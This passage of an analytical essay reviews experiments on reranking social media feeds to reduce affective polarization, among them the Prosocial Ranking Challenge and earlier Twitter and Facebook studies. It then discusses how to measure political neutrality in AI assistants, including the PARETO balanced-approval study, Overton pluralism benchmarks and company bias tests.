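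*Challenging Stereotypes* used GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, to read posts from 647 sources and flag those that went against political expectations, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician, or Texas producing more solar energy than California. The algorithm also used each participant's answers on nine issues to find posts in which a source they would usually agree with said something they would reject, or a source they would usually disagree with said something they would accept. It replaced the most political fifth of the feed with its own selections, alternating between liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning posts.

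*Add News* inserted posts from 95 outlets that two rating companies, NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, consider reliable. A quarter of the candidate posts came from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. The algorithm then chose stories that resembled posts already in the user's feed. News could make up at most 15 percent of a user's daily posts, and the algorithm removed nothing to make room for it.

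### The pooled results

The team committed in advance to pooling all five algorithms in its main analysis. The team's index of affective polarization combines the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. On average, the new feeds lowered the index by 0.027 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with an altered feed ended up less polarized than about 51 percent of the control group, compared with 50 percent if the feeds had no effect.

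On the thermometer alone, the gap between the two parties shrank by 1.5 points from an average of about 40. This result is less certain than the result for the index, because its 95 percent confidence interval runs from a reduction of about 3 points to an increase of 0.1.

Roughly half of the improvement came from people feeling cooler toward their own party and half from people feeling warmer toward the other party, though neither change was statistically significant by itself. Someone who wants citizens to listen to their opponents may not see cooler feelings toward one's own party as progress. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, rose by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, which is a better sign.

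The new feeds had no detectable effect on empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, well-being or knowledge of the news. They slightly worsened people's reported experience of the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations on an index of whether people had made meaningful connections, learned something useful, been affected negatively or seen something bad for the world. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* suggests that the decline may have occurred because the algorithms never went through a cycle of user testing and because news about the other side may be depressing.

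Stray and colleagues report that the new feeds cut active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, and raised it by 0.32 on X. These are changes of roughly 7 to 11 percent, since participants averaged only about 5.6 minutes a day on Facebook, 3.0 on X and 1.8 on Reddit on the computers with the extension. The team has no explanation for the difference between platforms, but reasonably concludes that existing feeds don't always maximize the time people spend on a site.

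However, the pooled time figures look wrong. They match Stray and colleagues' figures for the two Perspective algorithms alone to within 0.001 minutes, and the pooled counts of likes, shares and other actions also match. A simple average of all five algorithms gives 0.13 more minutes a day on X, 0.29 fewer on Facebook and 0.12 fewer on Reddit. The published totals may cover only two algorithms instead of five, in which case the gain on X across all five is less than half as large as reported.

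### Differences between the algorithms

The table shows each algorithm's effect compared with the control group. Polarization and reported experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day. An asterisk marks statistical significance at the 5 percent level.

| Algorithm | Polarization | Reported experience | Facebook time | X time | Reddit time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
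| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | +0.48* | −0.22* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51* | +0.01 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | +0.36* | −0.14 |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | +0.19 | −0.04 |

*Diverse Approval* is the algorithm most relevant to bridging in the strict sense, and its results are disappointing. It had the smallest estimated effect on polarization of the five. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.046 to a rise of about 0.024, so the true effect could be zero or as large as that of *Add News*. *Diverse Approval* was also the only algorithm that reduced time on X, by about 17 percent of the average.

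People with the *Diverse Approval* feed did not report a noticeably worse experience, even though they spent less time on X. Perhaps posts that both parties would accept are pleasant enough but easy to stop reading. Or perhaps GPT-4o-mini is bad at predicting what Republicans and Democrats value, in which case the experiment tested the model's predictions more than bridging. A version that used people's actual ratings, as Community Notes does, would help separate these explanations.

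*Uprank Bridging* had little effect until the team added penalties for hostile content. The versions with and without penalties are not statistically distinguishable, so this only hints that removing hostile content from a feed may matter more than adding kind content. The version with penalties has the best overall results in the table. It reduced polarization and raised time on X without a significant loss in reported experience, although people spent less time on Facebook and Reddit.

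*Add News* reduced polarization about as much but left people less happy with what they saw. *Challenging Stereotypes* also left them less happy, without a clear benefit. Stray and colleagues suggest that this happened because negative news upsets people, posts contradicting their preconceptions are unpleasant, and both algorithms replaced political posts with material from accounts that users did not follow. The last explanation doesn't fit the design very well, because *Add News* removed nothing, and *Diverse Approval* also replaced political posts but had almost no effect on reported experience.

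None of the outcomes measured fragmentation. The closest was news knowledge, which did not improve even among people who received extra news. *Diverse Approval* is the most likely of the five to have given people more in common, because it drew every user's posts from a single pool, while *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes* tailored some of theirs to the individual. The team recorded 196 million items that participants saw, which should be enough to calculate how much Democrats' and Republicans' feeds overlapped, but it had not analysed the items' text when it announced its results.

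### How far to trust the numbers

Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and entered the analysis, and 3,739 of those answered the final survey in January 2025. Dropout did not differ between the algorithm groups and the control group, so the comparison is still fair.

We also can't judge from the early losses whether people liked the new feeds, because more than 7,000 people removed the extension within the first week and the team left every feed unaltered for at least two weeks after sign-up. Stray and colleagues suspect that people left because they were confused about payment. Those who remained were unusual, though. They used social media partly on a desktop computer, 62 percent were Democrats or leaned Democratic, and they let researchers record their feeds for $10 and a chance to win $500.

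The survey results reflect less than six months of treatment. The two Perspective algorithms started on 6 September. The other three started a month later on X and Reddit, and on 21 October on Facebook. By the January survey, participants had seen altered feeds for about three to four months. The polarization estimate also includes the survey from the week before the election, when the later three algorithms had been running on Facebook for only a week or two. Stray and colleagues suggest that users take about three months to adjust to a new algorithm, and that the experiment probably captured the lasting effect. This seems optimistic because the estimate averages in such early answers.

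Another concern is the number of outcomes. The team preregistered ten primary outcomes, meaning that it publicly committed to them before the treatment began. *Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024) lists affective polarization alongside others such as mental health and political knowledge. If ten independent outcomes all had no true effect, there would be a 40 percent chance that at least one looked significant at the 5 percent level (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40). A strict correction would divide the threshold by ten and require a *p*-value below 0.005. The effect on polarization, with a *p*-value of about 0.02, would not meet that threshold, though the fall in reported experience would.

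Such a correction may be too strict here, because four of the five algorithms were meant to reduce polarization. The estimates for all five also point in the same direction. But they share one control group, and if that group became a little more polarized by chance, every algorithm would look more effective than it was. The result is probably real, but another experiment could easily find no effect.

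Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted these algorithms for everyone. The simplest reason is that the extension could not change what people saw on their phones. Just over half of the participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media, but the extension recorded an average of less than nine minutes a day across the three sites. This part of the argument is persuasive because most of the participants' scrolling was probably unaffected.

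The other reasons are more speculative. Less polarized users might share less polarizing material with their friends, and politicians and journalists might write differently if constructive posts reached more people. Neither could happen in an experiment that altered a few thousand scattered feeds. Writers could also respond by disguising hostile messages with polite language and personal stories. And if a whole platform became slightly less enjoyable, users might move to another one and lose the benefits.

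The experiment offers limited evidence about retention, because participants did not know which algorithm they had and could not switch. Members of the team are building GreenEarth, an open-source system that would let users of Bluesky and related apps select prosocial feeds. Their choices would show whether people pick such a feed when they know what it does.

### Earlier tests on Twitter and Facebook

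An obvious way to counter a one-sided feed is to add voices from the other side. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018) tried this in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, with Democrats and Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered people $11 to follow a bot for a month, without explaining what it would post. Each day, the bot retweeted 24 messages from politicians, opinion leaders, media organizations and non-profit groups on the opposing side.

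The Republicans who received the offer moved 0.12 points to the right on a seven-point scale of policy views. The estimated shift was 0.60 points for those who read the bot's messages closely enough to answer every question about them, but only 53 people did so. Democrats moved very slightly to the left, but the change was not significant. Bail and colleagues could not determine why Republicans moved to the right. They note that the bots only passed on messages from prominent people and organizations, and that political elites are more polarized than ordinary voters.

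*Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization* (Levy, 2020) used news outlets instead and got a more encouraging result. Levy offered Facebook users free subscriptions to up to four liberal or four conservative outlets, such as MSNBC or Fox News. About half accepted at least one, though they weren't paid to. Two months later, the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties was 0.58 points smaller among those offered opposing outlets than among those offered outlets that matched their views. Among people who subscribed, the estimated difference was 0.96 points. The outlets' political slant had no detectable effect on people's opinions.

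These two experiments don't directly contradict each other, because Bail and colleagues measured issue polarization and Levy's positive result was for affective polarization. Levy's participants came to dislike the other party a little less without agreeing with it any more. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* points out that the material also differed. A headline from an unfamiliar newspaper may be easier to tolerate than a message from an opposing politician.

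Levy also found that Facebook's algorithm showed people fewer posts from the opposing outlets they had subscribed to than from the like-minded ones. Ranking can therefore partly undo a user's decision to hear from the other side. A personalized assistant could do something similar if it gave more weight to a user's past reactions than to an explicit request for opposing arguments.

Another approach is to show people less from their own side. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta to change the feeds of 23,377 users from 24 September to 23 December 2020, which included the presidential election. The share of content that came from like-minded friends, pages and groups fell from 53.7 to 36.2 percent. This had no measurable effect on affective polarization, positions on issues or six other attitudes, and people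 spent about as much time on Facebook as before.

Nyhan and colleagues say they can rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more on all eight measures, which would not exclude an effect as small as the 0.027 in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. However, they report that their sample could detect an effect on affective polarization as small as 0.019, so a lack of precision probably doesn't explain the different results. The algorithms are a better explanation, because the Facebook experiment selected posts by who shared them, regardless of content. More of the freed space went to politically neutral sources than to opposing ones, and the share of uncivil content fell only from 3.15 to 2.81 percent.

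Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) focused on the hostile posts themselves in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*. They recruited 1,256 X users in the summer of 2024 and used a language model to check political posts for eight warning signs, including partisan animosity, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. A post with at least four counted as polarizing. For one week, one group saw 91 percent fewer of these posts than its control group, and afterwards felt 2.1 points warmer toward the other party. A separate group saw extra polarizing posts and felt 2.5 points colder than its own control group.

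Neither change significantly affected time on X, likes or reposts, and about three quarters of participants noticed no impact on their experience. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (*Science*, 2025) is consistent with the hint from the Prosocial Ranking Challenge that moving outrage down the feed is worthwhile. It gives little support to cross-cutting exposure, since seeing fewer hostile posts made one group warmer without any added arguments from the other side.

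### Comparing the sizes of the effects

Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-point effect with Piccardi's 2.1 and Levy's 0.96, and see early signs of replication. All three effects are small and in the same direction, but they measure different things. Piccardi and colleagues asked only about warmth toward the other party. The 1.5 points refer to the gap between feelings toward the two parties, and about half of that change seems to come from cooler feelings toward one's own side. If both studies were compared on warmth toward the other party alone, the Prosocial Ranking Challenge would have a much smaller effect than Piccardi's one-week study. Levy's 0.96 applies only to people who accepted a subscription, and it compares opposing news with like-minded news instead of with an unaltered feed.

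Researchers often translate such effects into years of rising polarization. Stray and colleagues use an increase of 0.6 points a year in the United States, which makes 1.5 points equal to two and a half years. Levy reports that the gap grew by 3.83 to 10.52 points between 1996 and 2016, depending on which survey respondents are included. At those rates, 1.5 points equals about three to nearly eight years. A clearer description is that a gap of 40 points fell to about 39.

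One-off treatments produce larger improvements at first. Stray and colleagues cite a 2025 meta-analysis by Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, which found an average improvement of 5.4 points from depolarization treatments, most of them single encounters such as watching an advertisement, taking a quiz or having a conversation. The meta-analysis raised serious doubts about how long the effects last and whether anyone could deliver the treatments to a whole population.

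An altered feed keeps working without anyone having to sign up for another session. If a one-off effect of 5.4 points halved every week, it would be down to 1.35 points after two weeks, less than the feeds achieved. The real rate of decay may be quite different, but the example shows how a small continuing effect could be worth more than a large temporary one. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge announcement calls the effects of an algorithmic change permanent and potentially compounding, but the experiment didn't test this. Nobody surveyed participants after their feeds returned to normal, and the short weekly questions inside the feeds detected no effect on feelings toward the other party, perhaps because few people answered them.

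### What happens to controversial topics

A feed can also reduce hostility by showing fewer posts about the subjects people fight over. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues studied 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook and found that a simple form of bridging can improve the quality of the top-ranked websites, but can also push down links about controversial topics. Community Notes has a similar problem because it displays too few notes on polarizing posts, but bridging in a feed can make the subject itself harder to find.

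To see why this happens, suppose a feed ranks posts by their approval rate on whichever side likes them less. A recipe that 90 percent of both sides approve of scores 90. A careful article about abortion, with approval from 60 percent of one side and 50 percent of the other, scores 50. A one-sided article about abortion, with approval from 85 percent of one side and 10 percent of the other, scores 10. Bridging correctly ranks the careful article above the one-sided one, but it ranks the recipe above both, so if there are enough recipes, nobody sees anything about abortion.

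Milli and colleagues propose that a platform apply bridging within each topic if it wants to keep its range of subjects. In the example, the platform would first decide how much of the feed should be about abortion, then use bridging to choose among the articles on abortion, which would select the careful one. Someone would still have to define the topics and decide how much of the feed each should get, and these are political choices that can't be derived from a bridging score.

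*Diverse Approval*, which Milli and Thorburn helped to design, already had a partial safeguard. It replaced political and social posts with others of the same kind and kept such posts above a minimum share of the feed. But it treated them all as one category, so an article about a popular infrastructure project could have replaced one about abortion. Stray and colleagues write that they want to make conflict more constructive without eliminating it, and a feed that dropped the hardest subjects would defeat that purpose. Such a feed could lower affective polarization while leaving people with fewer arguments in common.

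With a chatbot, the user's question sets the topic, so bridging only chooses among answers to that question. If the user asks about abortion, bridging can't substitute a recipe, as it could in a feed. But the answer both sides approve of could still be one that omits the arguments either side dislikes.

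## The PARETO study of answers that both sides approve

A designer can choose among a model's possible answers to a question about abortion much as a bridging feed chooses among posts. People on both sides rate each answer, and the assistant gives one that both sides accept. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a definition of political neutrality and tested it with 7,434 people in the United States. They call the resulting dataset PARETO. Stray is also the first author of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge.

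The study responds to the worry about fragmentation. Stray and colleagues would rather have one source of information that everyone trusts than several conflicting sources, each trusted by one faction.

To find the two sides, Community Notes infers a single divide from past ratings, while PARETO asks each rater for a position on the issue at hand, so the sides can change from one issue to the next. This was useful because most participants held a mix of liberal and conservative positions, and opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the main left-right divide. The drawback is that somebody has to decide in advance what the sides are.

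### Maximum equal approval

Let *s*₁(*x*, *y*) be the average approval, from 0 to 1, that people on side 1 give to answer *y* when the question is *x*, and let *s*₂(*x*, *y*) be the same for side 2. An answer is on the Pareto frontier if no other answer is better for one side without being worse for the other. Maximum equal approval belongs to the answer on the frontier with the smallest gap between the sides:

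chosen answer = the *y* on the frontier that minimizes |*s*₁(*x*, *y*) − *s*₂(*x*, *y*)|

The numbers in this table are illustrative:

| Answer | Side 1 | Side 2 | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: argues side 1's case | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 | yes |
| B: argues side 2's case | 0.35 | 0.78 | 0.43 | yes |
| C: presents both cases | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.02 | yes |
| D: refuses to answer | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | no |

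D has the smallest gap, but both sides prefer C, so D is not on the frontier. Of the three answers on the frontier, C has the smallest gap and therefore maximum equal approval. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) lists refusal among the ways to approximate neutrality. A refusal cannot have maximum equal approval if both sides prefer another answer.

A personalized assistant would give A to side 1 and B to side 2. If the sides are equally large, average approval would be 0.79, compared with 0.65 if everyone got C, so a company would give up 0.14 in average approval by giving everyone C. Choosing the single answer with the highest total approval wouldn't reliably select C either, because A would have a higher average if side 1 made up more than about 71 percent of users. Maximum equal approval doesn't depend on how large the sides are.

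In theory, the frontier covers every answer a model could write. Stray and colleagues assume that small changes in wording shift approval by small amounts, so the frontier is continuous and crosses the line of equal approval exactly once. In practice, researchers only know about the answers that people have rated, which can change the result. If nobody had written C, the refusal (D) would be on the frontier, because A is worse than D for side 2 and B is worse than D for side 1, and D would count as the most neutral answer available.

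### Twenty issues and eight kinds of answer

The team chose 20 policy issues on which Americans disagree about values, including abortion, gun control, the death penalty and a carbon tax. A standard survey question defined the two sides of each issue. The team took ten user questions per issue from Reddit, edited them lightly, and spread them evenly over five levels, from strongly for the policy to strongly against it. Some questions were neutral, such as "Should Abortion be legal?", and others were loaded, such as "Why isn't affirmative action racist?"

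Each of the 200 questions received eight answers of about 150 words, or 1,600 in total. Five were the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote an answer arguing for the policy, one arguing against it, and a balanced one. For the balanced answer, it condensed the two one-sided answers into paragraphs of equal length and added an opening that addressed the user's question and a closing that described the trade-offs without taking a side. The case for the policy came first in half of the balanced answers.

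Participants stated their position on four issues and read one randomly chosen answer about each, without knowing which model had written it. They then rated their agreement with seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response". Strong disagreement counts as 0, a neutral reply as 0.5, agreement as 0.75 and strong agreement as 1. A score of 0.60 therefore means that the average reply was somewhat more favourable than neutral, not that 60 percent of participants approved.

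Each answer had only about 19 raters, divided between two sides, so the main results average each kind of answer over the ten questions about an issue. They show which kinds of answer people on both sides tend to accept, but they can't be used to reliably pick the best wording for a particular question.

### Approval on each side

This table averages the approval scores over all 20 issues. Its last two columns show how often each kind of answer was on the frontier and how often it had maximum equal approval.

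| Kind of answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | On the frontier | Maximum equal approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 65% | 10% |
| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 35% | 15% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 75% | 15% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 5% | 0% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 50% | 0% |
| GPT, conservative case | 0.74 | 0.48 | 85% | 0% |
| GPT, liberal case | 0.47 | 0.75 | 70% | 0% |
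| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 85% | 60% |

On every issue, at least one kind of answer scored above 0.60 with both sides. The best answers on hate speech and school vouchers reached 0.70 with both, but high approval from both sides was harder to reach on abortion and healthcare. Balanced answers had maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. Grok's default answers resemble the refusal in the example, since the two sides rated them almost equally but usually preferred other answers. The other four defaults pleased liberals more on average, though most defaults pleased conservatives more on some issues, such as school vouchers.

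Average approval fell modestly when people got a balanced answer instead of one arguing their own side's case, from 0.74 to 0.68 among conservatives and from 0.75 to 0.69 among liberals. Both drops are under 10 percent and less than half the 0.14 drop in the illustrative example.

Approval fell much further on some issues. Balanced answers about abortion lost 26 percent of conservatives' approval, and those about shifting police funding to social services lost 14 percent of liberals'. Stray and colleagues attribute these drops to people who object to any mention of the other side's case. One participant rejected a balanced answer about school vouchers, saying the matter did not have two sides. The abortion result matters more than the average for understanding moral disagreement, because several of the other issues, such as the minimum wage and a carbon tax, are partly about economic effects.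 Giving both sides the same answer may be least welcome on issues where people's moral reasons differ most.

Answers to charged questions also received lower approval than answers to neutral ones, and the drop was largest for the models' default answers. This is a problem even for an assistant without memory, because the wording of a question can reveal which side the user is on. Two people who ask about affirmative action from opposite sides are asking different questions and may get different arguments in reply.

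### Trust and willingness to return

Two of the seven statements concerned the AI itself, one about trusting it and the other about returning to it with another question. People agreed with these less than they approved of the answers, but the ratings rose and fell together. Stray and colleagues report the same overall pattern for all the statements, with balanced answers averaging above 0.60 on both sides. They infer that a neutral assistant could succeed commercially. According to a Stanford Graduate School of Business summary of a related study, a small change to many models' instructions produced more neutral answers, which more users trusted.

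This is weak evidence of retention, because participants stated an intention immediately after rating an answer and had nothing else to choose from. PRISM-X found that stated preferences were a poor guide to what people did. Each side also still gave its highest ratings to answers that argued its own case, so the commercial incentive to take the user's side remains, though it is smaller than one might fear. Experiments that offered a choice between whole chatbots are a better test.

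Participants' written comments suggest that balanced answers also have the advantage of rarely putting people off. Only 4 percent of balanced answers received a very low average rating across the seven statements, compared with 7 percent of default answers and 14 percent of one-sided ones. The figure for one-sided answers includes ratings from people who read the case against their own side. A company that didn't know its users' politics would therefore have a good reason to choose balanced answers, but one that did could avoid most of the bad reactions by giving each user the version that favors their side.

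PARETO did not include a personalized assistant. The one-sided answers are a reasonable substitute, but real personalization can be subtler than an essay for one side, and users might like it more. Participants also judged a single answer to a stranger's question and could not follow up. Someone paid a few dollars to read a balanced answer may be more patient with it than someone who asked because a relative has just had an abortion.

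The study also did not measure whether people changed their views, felt warmer toward the other side or remembered its arguments. If everyone who asks a question gets the same balanced answer, they all receive the same arguments, as in the example of Ana and Ben. But only 9 percent of the comments on well-liked balanced answers mentioned a new consideration, about the same as for default answers (7 percent). A short summary of two familiar positions may add little to what people already share.

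### Nuance in the PRISM conversations

The earlier paper *Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) examined answers to people's own questions. It used PRISM, whose participants later returned for PRISM-X. PRISM contains 7,960 English-language conversations with 21 models. Participants chose to talk about anything they liked, their values or a controversial subject, and rated up to four competing answers.

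Kyrychenko and colleagues scored the answers with Jigsaw's Perspective classifiers, which the *Uprank Bridging* feed also used. The reasoning classifier measures whether an answer makes specific, well-supported points, and the nuance classifier measures whether it includes several points of view. The two scores were so closely related that the researchers multiplied them into one measure. This measure predicted high ratings better than any other, and most strongly in conversations about controversial subjects.

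The published percentages are too large, however. Kyrychenko and colleagues report that an increase of 10 percentage points in the combined score raised an answer's odds of getting the top rating by 18 percent. They calculated this by dividing the effect of a full change from 0 to 1 by ten, but effects on odds multiply instead of adding up. Their coefficients imply the following increases:

| Type of conversation | Published increase in odds | Increase implied by the coefficient |
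|---|---|---|
| All | 18% | 11% |
| Unguided | 12% | 8% |
| About values | 27% | 14% |
| About a controversial subject | 33% | 16% |

The three types of conversation rank in the same order after the correction. This supports the PARETO finding that many people like to see several points of view on a contested question. But more nuanced answers may also be longer or better in other ways, and the analysis did not adjust for length.

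People who thought it important for an AI to reflect their values gave less weight to reasoning and nuance than other people did, and more to curiosity, such as follow-up questions. These are probably the people most interested in a personalized assistant. If so, an assistant trained on its user's ratings would learn to provide less nuance to users who chose it because it agreed with them. People who wrote toxic messages also rated toxic answers higher than other people did, so training on their ratings could similarly lead the assistant to give them more toxic answers.

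The analysis also suggests that a measure of bridging designed for feeds can fail when applied to assistants. *Uprank Bridging* rewarded personal stories in posts, but PRISM participants gave lower ratings to chatbot answers that resembled personal stories. This may be because a story that humanizes a stranger on Reddit seems fake when a chatbot tells it.

### Counting viewpoints instead of approval

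Another approach to contested questions is to check which viewpoints an answer includes. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) calls a response Overton-pluralistic if it contains all the potentially reasonable answers in the Overton window, the range of positions that public debate treats as acceptable. The paper warns that a badly chosen window can produce false balance.

In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) scored eight models' answers to 60 questions by the share of viewpoints each answer covered. The 1,208 participants, all in the United States, wrote down their views and voted on each other's statements, and the researchers grouped people who voted alike. An answer covers a group's viewpoint if the group's members give it an average rating of at least 4 out of 5 for how well it represents them. On gun control, for example, the researchers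 found six viewpoints, so an answer that covered two would score 0.33. If 61 percent of people held one of those two views and 5 percent held the other, a version of the score weighted by popularity would be about 0.66.

The models averaged between 0.35 and 0.41. Even the best answers from all eight models combined covered only 69 percent of the viewpoints. A PARETO-style balanced answer could have the same weakness, because its two paragraphs might satisfy both main sides on gun control but still leave out four of the six viewpoints.

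Poole-Dayan and colleagues also found that models with higher coverage tended to seem more politically slanted in a separate study. They suggest that a single centrist answer can look neutral while omitting minority views. Their reasoning is sound, but the correlation of −0.41 could easily be due to chance because the comparison covered only seven models.

Coverage is more closely related to fragmentation than approval is. If two people each get answers that cover all six viewpoints, they have all six in common, whether or not they enjoyed reading the answers. However, Stray and colleagues point out that adding a viewpoint can never lower a coverage score, even when it makes the answer too long to read or drives one side away.

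A model could also raise its coverage by listing positions that hardly anyone holds. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore pairs coverage with validity:

coverage = viewpoints both in the answer and held by people ÷ viewpoints held by people

validity = viewpoints both in the answer and held by people ÷ viewpoints in the answer

If people hold six viewpoints and an answer lists eight, five of which match theirs, its coverage is 5/6 and its validity is 5/8. Both scores depend on who decides which viewpoints count.

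*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) compared models' answers with the separate claims that people had made in real discussions. The models covered systematically fewer viewpoints once a user had revealed a belief. An assistant that remembers its user's opinions could therefore fail to give a common answer, even if the same model gives good ones to users it knows nothing about.

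### The companies' own tests

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also publish results on political neutrality. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, each asked from five political angles. GPT-5 graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing a political opinion as the model's own, covering one side selectively, and refusing without good reason. Bias was close to zero on neutral questions and moderate on emotionally charged ones, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use showed signs of political bias.

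Among the five defaults that human raters judged in PARETO, however, the answers of GPT 5.4, a later model, had the largest gap between liberal and conservative approval. This is compatible with the 0.01 percent result, since an answer can avoid all five faults and still use arguments that one side finds more convincing. The 0.01 percent is also low because most of what people ask ChatGPT has nothing to do with politics.

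Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) used 1,350 pairs of requests that approach a topic from opposing perspectives, such as requests for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and for one defending the Republican alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two responses were equally helpful and detailed. The even-handedness scores were 97 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96 for Grok 4, 95 for Claude Opus 4.1, 94 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89 for GPT-5 and 66 for Llama 4.

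A high score for even-handedness is little evidence that two users see the same arguments, so a model can score very well and still contribute to fragmentation. If Ana asks for the case for assisted dying and Ben asks for the case against it, two equally strong one-sided essays would get a perfect score, even if they had no argument in common. Anthropic also measured how often responses acknowledged opposing views, and the highest rate was 46 percent, for Claude Opus 4.1. Users often ask for one-sided essays, so writing them is not a fault in the models.

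Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) reports that Llama 4 refused fewer than 2 percent of questions on debated political and social topics, down from 7 percent for Llama 3.3, and gave answers with a strong political lean half as often. The announcement does not explain how Meta chose the questions or graded the answers. Anthropic tested six models on its own prompts and found that Llama 4 refused most often, at 9 percent, so the choice of prompts evidently matters. Meta has since said its Muse Spark model is at the frontier in avoiding ideological bias.

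Stray and colleagues criticize the companies' tests as proprietary and opaque. This is unfair to Anthropic, which released its prompts and grading instructions. But they are right that the companies rely on models instead of people to judge the answers. Model graders agree with each other more than people do, but they can make the same mistake repeatedly. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes graded a pair as even-handed even though one response sounded helpful and neutral without doing what the user had asked.

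### Bland answers and minority moral views

Stray and colleagues expect the winning answer to contain the strongest fair arguments for both sides, because they think people will rate an answer lower if it makes a weak case for their own side or a misleading case for the other. An answer can also win approval from both sides by giving neither much to object to, but they expect such answers to do less well.

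That would be an excellent result, but PARETO did not test it. Stray and colleagues cite the hostile media effect, people's tendency to see even-handed coverage as biased against them. The very strength of an opposing argument can therefore lower approval, which would push the winning answer toward weaker arguments on both sides. The written comments are mildly encouraging on this point. Of the comments on the few balanced answers that people strongly disliked, 18 percent called the answer generic, compared with 15 percent for disliked default answers. But people who liked a balanced answer praised its evidence only 3 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for default answers. The 150-word limit may explain some of this.

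A more serious objection is that seeking equal approval could exclude moral views that begin with few supporters and later prove right. In 1750, few people in Britain or its colonies wanted to abolish slavery. An assistant seeking equal approval then might have balanced two positions on how to regulate the slave trade and left out abolition. Enslaved people, who had the most at stake, would not have been among the raters.

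Stray and colleagues respond to the criticism that formal equality preserves existing power. They argue that equal approval helps a minority once its view counts as a side, because its approval then matters as much as the majority's. For example, slave owners would have read an abolitionist argument in the common answer, whereas a personalized assistant could have left it out. Stray and colleagues add that favouring the weaker side would drive the other side away from the shared source, and that people often disagree about which side is weaker.

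It is hard for a small group to count as a side. Stray and colleagues suggest a clustering method that guarantees representation to any like-minded group that makes up at least 1/*k* of the population, where *k* is the number of sides. A group must therefore make up half the population if there are two sides, or 20 percent if there are five. Guaranteeing a place for a view that 5 percent of people hold would take 20 sides, and few people would want to read an answer that long. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that this rule represents people instead of ideas, so a good argument with few supporters is not guaranteed a place.

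More broadly, they reply that not every AI has to be neutral. They argue that a society needs some widely used and broadly trusted models, but that there are good reasons to build others for advocacy and activism. This answers the fear that equal approval would silence minority moral views altogether. It does less to help those views reach new people, since an advocacy chatbot will mostly attract users who already sympathize with its cause.

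A designer could reduce the problem by using equal approval only for the default answer and letting users ask for other views. Anthropic already wants Claude to make the best case for most viewpoints on request. This approach would keep a shared starting point without hiding unpopular arguments, but users could only ask for views they already knew existed.

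## Chatbots that argue the other side

A devil's-advocate mode can raise arguments that users don't know to ask for, because the assistant works out what they think and argues against it unprompted. It does this with the same information that ordinary personalization uses to cater to users' views.

In principle, this could restore a lot of common ground. In the assisted-dying example, Ana had seen arguments 1, 2 and 3, and Ben had seen 3, 4 and 5. If Ana's assistant argues against her with 4 and 5, and Ben's argues against him with 1 and 2, both will have seen all five. If each assistant uses only the argument it predicts will work best, say 5 for Ana and 1 for Ben, Ana and Ben will share three of the five.

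Designers can have the chatbot argue the opposing side or have the user argue it. They also choose whether the chatbot is blunt or collaborative, whether it speaks as an AI or claims to be a Democrat or a Republican, and whether it argues unprompted or waits until the user presses a button. Researchers have tested all of these options except the button, mostly in single conversations with paid participants in the United States.

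### Why give the role to a machine

Groups have long used devil's advocates to keep their members from agreeing too quickly. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) reviews research in which teams made better and more creative decisions when one member was assigned to challenge the prevailing opinion. But people tend to argue weakly for things they don't believe, and colleagues may dislike or isolate someone who keeps objecting. A chatbot has no social standing to lose and can argue competently for almost any position.

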